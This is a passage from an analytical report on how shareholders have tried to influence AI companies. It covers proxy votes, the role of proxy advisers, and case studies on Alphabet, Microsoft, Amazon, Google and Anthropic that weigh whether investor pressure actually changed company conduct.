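Of the companies that disclosed board oversight, 63% assigned it to a committee and the rest to the whole board. Meta named a responsible committee but did not report its directors' skills or training, and Wenger thought some investors might find this insufficient for a company that uses AI so heavily. Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, did well on every measure and received no AI proposals. Wenger suggested that good disclosure might have deterred them, though sponsors also tend to choose famous technology companies.

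Investors are more demanding in surveys than in votes. In Glass Lewis' 2024 survey, 49% of American investors wanted companies to write AI oversight into a committee charter or similar document. When SHARE requested this at Alphabet in 2026, about 11% of Class A votes were in favour. Survey results can give small and giant funds equal weight, whereas votes are weighted by shares. Investors who like an idea in general may also doubt that a particular company needs it.

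ISS judges most AI proposals case by case. It considers whether the company has already responded, how its disclosure compares with that of its peers, and whether the request is too burdensome. Its *2026 Sustainability Proxy Voting Guidelines Updates* also include a section on AI, but that policy applies only to clients who choose it.

### How far recommendations move votes

Some of the managers' published reasons seem to come from a shared source. Allianz Global Investors, Candriam and Principal gave identical explanations for supporting the training-data request at Microsoft. Allianz and Legal & General also used the same sentence about Chipotle. The most likely source is a proxy adviser's report, though Stewart and Meng do not identify the source.

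A manager that borrows an adviser's wording may still have made its own decision. Principal opposed four of the 15 proposals, while Allianz and Candriam backed all of them. Advisers probably have the most influence on smaller managers that cannot study thousands of ballots.

BlackRock says it does not follow any proxy adviser's recommendations. An adviser's support could therefore help an AI proposal win a substantial minority of votes, but a majority would usually require votes from at least some of the largest managers.

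### The retreat from pressing companies

The largest managers, BlackRock and Vanguard, sharply reduced their support for prominent environmental, social and governance proposals in 2023, before the political events of 2025, according to Morningstar's *Proxy-Voting Insights*. Most of the AI votes that Stewart and Meng studied took place in the first half of 2024, so later government pressure cannot explain them.

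That pressure has since made it riskier to challenge companies. In February 2025 SEC staff warned investors that own more than 5% of a company against pressing its managers for specific changes, for example by making their votes for directors conditional on those changes. An investor that does so may have to replace its short ownership report with a much more demanding one. This is a serious burden for a manager that holds more than 5% of many companies.

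State Street has since published rules for its meetings with American companies. Georgeson interprets them as requiring the companies to set the agenda now. State Street can still discuss AI if a company raises it as a material issue, but a company can easily avoid the subject by not raising it.

Support for environmental and social proposals has fallen to very low levels:

- State Street supported about 6% of sustainability proposals worldwide in 2025, down from nearly 30% in 2021, according to the Society for Corporate Governance's *State Street Reports on 2025 Stewardship Activity* (2026).
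- Vanguard supported none of the 241 environmental and social proposals it considered at US companies in 2025, as the same society reported in *Vanguard Releases Investment Stewardship Report* (2026).
- BlackRock supported one of 318 worldwide in the year to June 2026.

Stewart (2026), in *Sustainability*, looked at proposals that won at least 30% of independent votes. Over three years, European managers' average support for these proposals fell by 3 points to 91%, while American managers' support fell by 11 points to 31%. Only 30 proposals reached the 30% level in the 2025 season, compared with more than 100 in each of the previous five years. Eight of the 30 concerned social issues at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so large technology companies are still among those where such a proposal is more likely to do well.

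Proxy advisers have also become less supportive. Until 2026, ISS generally supported many common kinds of environmental and social proposal, including requests for human rights reports. It now judges them case by case, citing low support and changing investor opinion, according to Cooley's *More on "ISS Releases 9 Benchmark Policy Updates for the US"*. Investors who follow ISS may now vote for fewer proposals, which could lower support further.

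ISS published the new policy on 25 November 2025, and it took effect in February 2026. Microsoft's vote on 8 December 2026 will therefore be the first on its human rights checks under that policy. If support falls below last year's 26%, the change at ISS may be part of the reason.

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14366, which directed federal agencies to review how proxy advisers operate. According to Lewis, Rothstein and colleagues' *Petition on SEC Rule 14a-8 Reform*, the order also asked the SEC to consider curbing environmental, social and governance proposals. ISS had published its new policy two weeks earlier, so the order did not cause that change. But according to BCLP's *Proxy Advisors Under Scrutiny* (2026), the advisers were already under pressure from Missouri's attorney general, who had begun investigating them in July 2025 for allegedly promoting "radical"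 agendas.

Glass Lewis is phasing out its benchmark policy and plans to offer several perspectives in each report. ISS now sells reports without recommendations, according to BCLP's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season*. J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo have replaced proxy advisers with their own AI systems. Majority Action warns that an AI system trained mainly on financial measures and past votes may assess economy-wide risks poorly. Such a system could also learn its owner's habit of opposing proposals about such risks.

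Support for the training-data request at Microsoft fell from 36% in December 2024 to 13% a year later, while support for similar requests at Alphabet and Meta held steady. A drop that large could have happened because a few managers changed their votes or because an adviser changed its recommendation, but the published totals are not enough to tell which.

### Splitting the vote and letting clients choose

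On 12 January 2026, Vanguard divided its fund management between two subsidiaries, each with an independent stewardship team, according to Vanguard's *Illustrative beneficial ownership information*. BlackRock also has separate stewardship teams for its index funds and its actively managed funds. Campaigners now have more teams to persuade, but one team's refusal no longer determines how a manager votes all its shares.

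Managers are also handing some votes back to clients. In June 2026, BlackRock's programme, Voting Choice, was open to $3.96 trillion of index investments. Clients with $923 billion used it, which is 23% of the eligible money and about a tenth of BlackRock's index shares. Vanguard (2026) plans to extend its programme to all its US share index funds by the end of 2027, which would cover $6.4 trillion.

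These programmes let clients choose from a menu of voting policies, so a saver who worries about AI needs to find one that would support the relevant proposals. If most savers do not choose a policy, the manager's own policy will still decide most of the votes.

### What savers say they want

PensionBee, a British online pension provider, surveyed savers in April 2024 and compared their answers with that spring's shareholder votes. FF News' *Shareholders Of Tech Giants Fail To Address Pension Savers’ Concerns Surrounding AI* reports that 72% of the customers surveyed wanted shareholders to use their votes to influence how technology companies use AI.

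| Proposal | Savers in favour | All votes | Outside shareholders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon, committee on AI risks | 45% | 10% | 11% |
| Meta, misinformation report | 68% | 17% | 54% |
| Alphabet, misinformation report | 68% | 18% | 46% |

PensionBee compared savers' support with all votes cast, which exaggerates the gap at Meta and Alphabet because the founders outvote everyone else. Using Stewart and Meng's figures for outside shareholders, the gap is 14 points at Meta and 22 at Alphabet. The 34-point gap at Amazon is real, although fewer than half of the savers supported that proposal.

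The surveys are weak evidence. One covered 378 PensionBee customers and the other 1,000 British residents with pensions, and the article does not make clear which group produced the 45% and 68%. A random sample of 378 would have a margin of error of about 5 points, but customers who answer their pension provider's questions may not be typical of savers. The article also omits the wording of the questions and whether respondents saw the boards' arguments. A saver who supports a report on misinformation might change their mind after learning what the company already publishes.

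Savers also give up nothing by saying yes in such a survey. The surveys are better evidence that people want their managers to take AI seriously than that they would accept lower returns for safety. PensionBee's published results do not cover that trade-off.

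## Whether investors have changed what AI companies do

Investors lose nearly all their votes on AI, but companies have sometimes made changes that investors wanted. Four questions help to decide whether the investors deserve the credit:

1. Did the company act after investors asked? A request that arrives after the decision cannot have caused it.
2. Did the company give investors as a reason? Companies prefer to credit their own judgement, so their silence proves little. An admission under questioning counts for more.
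3. What else could explain the change? Regulators, journalists, employees and competitors often push in the same direction as investors, and harder.
4. Did the company change its conduct, for example by refusing a customer or delaying a model, or did it only publish a document or rearrange its committees?

Campaigners' lists of successes leave out the companies that ignored them or did the opposite of what they asked. Google's decision to drop its pledge on weapons is therefore as relevant as the apparent victories.

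### Alphabet's risk committee

Alphabet's board created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025. SHARE's notice to shareholders attributes the new committee to the settlement of a lawsuit. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* instead credits SHARE's proposal to make the Audit Committee responsible for AI, because the company acted before the vote. But SHARE made that proposal after the October changes, to object to them.

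Earlier proposals are better candidates. The Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, or ICCR (2023), records a 2023 proposal that cited AI as one reason the existing committee might not be able to oversee so many risks. It won 8.4% of the vote. A similar request in 2024 won 7.4%, so neither put much pressure on the board.

The lawsuit was about competition law. In 2021, two public pension funds, one for police officers and firefighters in Detroit and one for employees of Bucks County, Pennsylvania, sued Alphabet's directors. It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any benefit goes to the company. The funds alleged that for more than a decade the board had failed to deal with signs that Google's conduct was exposing the company to antitrust cases. Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement*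 (2025), written by the funds' lawyers, lists what Alphabet agreed to: the committee, a company-wide compliance programme called RegReady, and $500 million to run both over ten years.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025) records both sides explaining the deal to Judge Rita Lin. Boris Feldman, Alphabet's lawyer, said the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that he did not believe the company would otherwise have agreed to it. Patrick Coughlin, for the funds, said the two sides had argued about it for a year and a half.

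Both lawyers wanted Lin to approve the settlement, which gave them a reason to credit the lawsuit. But both said that no comparable technology company had such a committee, so Alphabet was not copying its peers. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that Lin entered the final judgment on 22 October 2025, the same date as the charter on Alphabet's *Risk and Compliance Committee* page.

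Lin was more sceptical about the rest of the settlement. Alphabet had begun many of the other reforms before it settled, and she thought government investigations had probably caused them. She also questioned the value of the $500 million promise, comparing it to promising her teenage son an allowance of at least $15 when he already received $20.

Alphabet spent $11 million on RegReady in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. The funds' lawyers pointed out that $500 million was nearly four times the total for those three years. But ten years at the 2024 rate would cost $780 million. Feldman expected Alphabet to spend the money much faster than the deadline required, but did not promise it. By the end of the hearing, Lin thought the committee was the main achievement.

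Investors caused Alphabet to create the committee by suing over antitrust, but the committee's effect on AI is doubtful. Its charter does not mention AI, and it met only once in 2025. On the day the board adopted that charter, it also removed the wording on civil and human rights from Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*. Investors who wanted a committee with written responsibility for AI's effects on people therefore had less than before.

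The case shows that shareholders can win something at a company whose founders control the outcome of every shareholder vote. It took them more than four years, and their lawyers sought about $80 million in fees. The funds could point to fines and court rulings against Google. An investor worried about catastrophic risk would struggle to build a similar case unless a developer seemed to be ignoring a law on AI safety.

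### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The *Guardian* described this as the first known case of a US technology company ending services to the Israeli military since the Gaza war began, according to JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs.

Human rights groups, employees and shareholders had been pressing Microsoft before it blocked an Israeli military unit's access to some of its cloud services, according to AFSC's *Microsoft revokes Israeli military access to technology used to surveil Palestinians*. AFSC is a Quaker organisation that campaigns on the issue, so it has reason to credit campaigners, but it attributes the decision to newspaper reports about the unit's surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, gave the same explanation, according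 to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025).

The timing supports this explanation. In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence of misuse. The *Guardian* published its report on 6 August. Microsoft announced a formal review nine days later (Microsoft, 2025) and cut off the services within two months of the report. Its standard terms already prohibited this kind of surveillance, and *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology* (Davies and Abraham, 2025) reports that the company told Israeli officials the unit had broken those terms. Once Microsoft had confirmed the facts, it would have struggled to justify doing nothing.

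The investors behind the human rights proposal had to file it months before the December meeting, so Microsoft probably knew about it when it acted. The proposal may have made managers respond faster, but Microsoft has never said so, and the newspaper report and the staff campaign would probably have led it to act anyway.

Investors may have influenced what Microsoft disclosed, while journalists seem to have caused the change in its conduct. Microsoft told shareholders before the vote that it was improving its checks. Six months after 26% of the votes went against it, the company published a summary of its investigation, which partly met the investors' request. Human Rights Watch (2025) and others wanted far more. They called on Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to abuses by Israeli government bodies, whereas Smith said the company's wider cybersecurity work for Israel would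 continue.

### Amazon's pause on police face recognition

Amazon shareholders voted in 2019 and on 27 May 2020 on proposals about Rekognition, the company's face recognition software. The sponsors feared that police and other government agencies would use it to violate people's rights. The proposals failed, but on 10 June 2020 Amazon announced that it would bar police from using the software for a year. It later extended the pause indefinitely.

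Amazon's pause on police use of its face recognition technology followed the shareholder proposals, but it was probably a response to the protests against police racism that spread across the United States after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd on 25 May 2020. Two other companies acted in the same week, which suggests a cause that affected all three. IBM announced that it was leaving the general face recognition business two days before Amazon acted, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police the day after. Amazon said it hoped the pause would give Congress time to pass rules, and it did not mention shareholders.

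The proposals may still have helped. Amazon's board had to consider the subject and defend its position each time, so its directors knew the arguments when public opinion shifted. This is plausible but hard to test, because civil rights groups, academic researchers and Amazon's own employees had been making the same arguments.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to use AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that this came weeks after President Trump's inauguration. According to The Next Web, Google cited global competition for leadership in AI.

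In 2024, sponsors of a shareholder proposal on board oversight said it was unclear how Alphabet's board resolved tensions between the company's AI principles and its financial goals (Investor Alliance for Human Rights, 2024). Shareholders rejected the proposal, and eight months later Google removed the exclusions from the principles.

The table lists Google's actions alongside those of investors. It also draws on Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026), Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*, PRI's *Report on Human Rights Risks in Conflict-Affected and High-Risk Areas* and Reuters' *Alphabet investors push for safeguards on use of its cloud, AI tech* (2026).

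| Date | Google | Investors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June 2024 | – | 7.4% vote for a committee to oversee AI |
| February 2025 | Drops the pledge | – |
| June 2025 | – | 4.5% vote for an independent report on military and surveillance customers |
| December 2025 | Gemini powers a new Pentagon AI service | – |
| February 2026 | Leaves a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms | – |
| March 2026 | Supplies AI agents for the Pentagon's unclassified systems | – |
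| 27 April 2026 | Agrees to classified work | – |
| 29 April 2026 | – | Reuters reports a letter from investors asking for a meeting |
| June 2026 | – | 6.0% vote for a report on government use of customer data |

Google dropped the pledge after the deadline for filing proposals for the June 2025 meeting, so investors could not file a proposal in response until 2026. Zevin organised the April 2026 letter, whose signatories asked whether Google's government contracts let it intervene or cancel if a customer misused its technology. The 42 organisations and 14 individuals who signed managed $1.15 trillion but owned only about $2.2 billion of Alphabet's shares, or 0.05% of the company.

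Zevin Asset Management's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026) argued that the old pledge had been a "red line", and that without it investors had no objective way to judge when Alphabet would refuse a contract. The proposal asked for a report on the risks but did not ask Google to restore the pledge.

Alphabet called the requested report duplicative. Lauren Compere of Boston Common, which co-filed the proposal, told Reuters that the company had had plenty of chances to talk but had not "come to the table". Fortune quoted Marcela Pinilla of Zevin as saying that support from Norway's sovereign wealth fund showed the concern went beyond a handful of investors. Class A support was at most about 18.5%, higher than the 11.9% of independent votes that Reuters estimated for the 2025 request. But the requests differed, and neither changed the policy.

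Google showed some restraint when it withdrew from the drone contest. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reports that the withdrawal followed an internal ethics review. No investor seems to have claimed credit. Otherwise the company moved steadily towards military work, even though hundreds of its employees objected. It had a commercial reason to do so, since in 2022 it had won a share of a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Investors with 0.05% of the shares could offer no comparable incentive, and the founders could outvote them.

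### Withdrawn proposals and new reports

The AFL-CIO withdrew its requests for AI transparency reports at Disney and Comcast because it reached agreements with both companies. These agreements are among the best evidence that investors can win concessions on AI. A company that makes a promise to avoid a shareholder vote is most likely responding to the sponsor's request, although its managers may already have been planning to do what they promised. Both companies mainly use AI in their businesses and do not develop the most advanced models. The agreements also concerned disclosure, so they provide little evidence about whether either company now uses AI differently.

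The number of withdrawn shareholder proposals is poor evidence that investors have changed what companies do, because a sponsor can withdraw without winning anything. According to Glass Lewis, sponsors withdrew three of the twelve proposals that Amazon tried to exclude in 2025. Some may have reached a deal, and others may have expected to lose.

Timing alone doesn't show that investors prompted a company's AI reports. Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) dates the company's regular reporting on its AI principles to 2019, years before shareholders first voted on generative AI. Microsoft published its first annual report on responsible AI in May 2024, five months after 21% of votes supported Arjuna's request for a report on misinformation, but it had promised the White House such a report in July 2023, before the vote.

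### Counting companies with AI principles and AI committees

Investors also cite the growing number of companies with AI policies. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's campaign, 19 of the first 44 companies that investors contacted later published their first AI principles. During the same period, the launch of ChatGPT led many companies to write AI policies for their own reasons, and European lawmakers were negotiating the EU's AI Act.

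In Heeb and Kölbel's climate experiment, companies that received no letter adopted climate targets about three quarters as often as those that did. If the same ratio applied to AI principles, a rough estimate is that 14 of the 19 companies would have published them without pressure. The real number could be lower, because the coalition held meetings as well as sending letters, and some companies privately credited its pressure.

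Counts of board oversight can also mislead. SHARE said in a notice to Alphabet's shareholders that 63% of S&P 100 companies had assigned AI to a specific committee. Glass Lewis' figure was 63% of the companies that disclosed any board oversight of AI, and only 54% of the S&P 100 did. The correct share is therefore about 34%, a minority of the index.

SHARE (2026) also named six companies that had made a board committee responsible for AI, including Comcast, Microsoft and Meta. Investors had filed AI proposals at all three, but this does not show that the proposals caused the change. Glass Lewis found good disclosure at Lockheed Martin, which had received no AI proposals. Testing whether investors made a difference would require comparing companies they had pressed with similar ones they had left alone. The Alliance could make a first attempt, since it assesses 200 companies and has contacted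 only some of them, but it chose those companies deliberately and they may have differed from the rest at the start.

### Safety policies, model releases and safety budgets

There is no clear public case of an investor strengthening a frontier developer's safety policy, delaying one of its models or increasing its spending on safety. Tallinn credited Anthropic itself with delaying Claude. Alphabet's $500 million is for legal compliance, though Feldman told the court that much of it might be spent on AI regulation in Europe. Alphabet also works with outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Several investors ask companies for something similar, but Alphabet does not attribute this work to investors.

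The best-documented attempt by investors to influence a frontier developer's policy went in the opposite direction. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful uses" of their models. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. President Trump then called on the company to help the government phase out its systems. *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (Reuters, 2026) reported in March that investors were pushing to calm the dispute.

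Fortune (2026) described divisions among roughly 270 investors, some of whom disliked the hard line taken by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and declined to take Anthropic's side. The investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution. Anthropic nevertheless kept both exceptions.

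Anthropic's contract dispute is some evidence that a developer can hold to a safety policy when its investors are uneasy, but it was not a severe test. The contract was reportedly worth about $200 million, which is little for a company raising billions, and investors disagreed about how much damage the dispute would do. They may also have asked only for a compromise. Reuters could not establish what the talks involved, so it is unclear whether any investor asked Anthropic to give up the exceptions.

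### Influence that leaves no record

Investors who prefer private meetings can object that this kind of test is unfair to them. Executives may concede more easily when they don't have to admit it, and an investor who boasts about a concession may not get another meeting. If so, the most effective engagement would be the hardest for outsiders to see.

Alphabet's committee gives this argument some support. The pension funds and the company negotiated over it for a year and a half. Outsiders learned how hard Alphabet had resisted when a judge asked questions at a public hearing. Even afterwards, a detailed analysis of the annual meeting credited the wrong investors.

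The argument that investors influence AI companies privately could credit any investor with any change, and private pressure can also work against safety. Semafor's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reported that the company's investors kept quiet in public during the dispute. One investor feared that speaking up would make things worse, and another said Anthropic had asked them to say nothing. Their silence could have concealed support for the company or pressure on it. If unseen pressure for caution counts as influence, so does unseen pressure for faster releases and larger contracts, which most investors have a stronger financial reason to apply.

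Private influence from investors is also unlikely to explain changes at the largest companies, most of which avoided substantive talks with the World Benchmarking Alliance's coalition. The biggest fund managers do get meetings, but a manager that votes against AI proposals because it thinks the company is already doing enough has little reason to ask for more in private.

Investors could produce better evidence without giving up confidentiality by recording each request and its date before the company acts, then publishing the record a few years later. The record would show whether the request came first and how closely the result matched it, but a well-informed investor might still have asked for something the company already planned. A coalition could address this by choosing at random which companies to contact first, as Heeb and Kölbel did with their letters. Thousands of listed companies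 use AI, so there are plenty to compare.

Randomly choosing which companies investors engage would reveal little about frontier developers, because there are too few of them. Evidence about those companies will have to come from board minutes, emails and testimony. Shareholders can sometimes get these through the courts, as two pension funds did when they used Delaware law to obtain Alphabet's board papers before suing.
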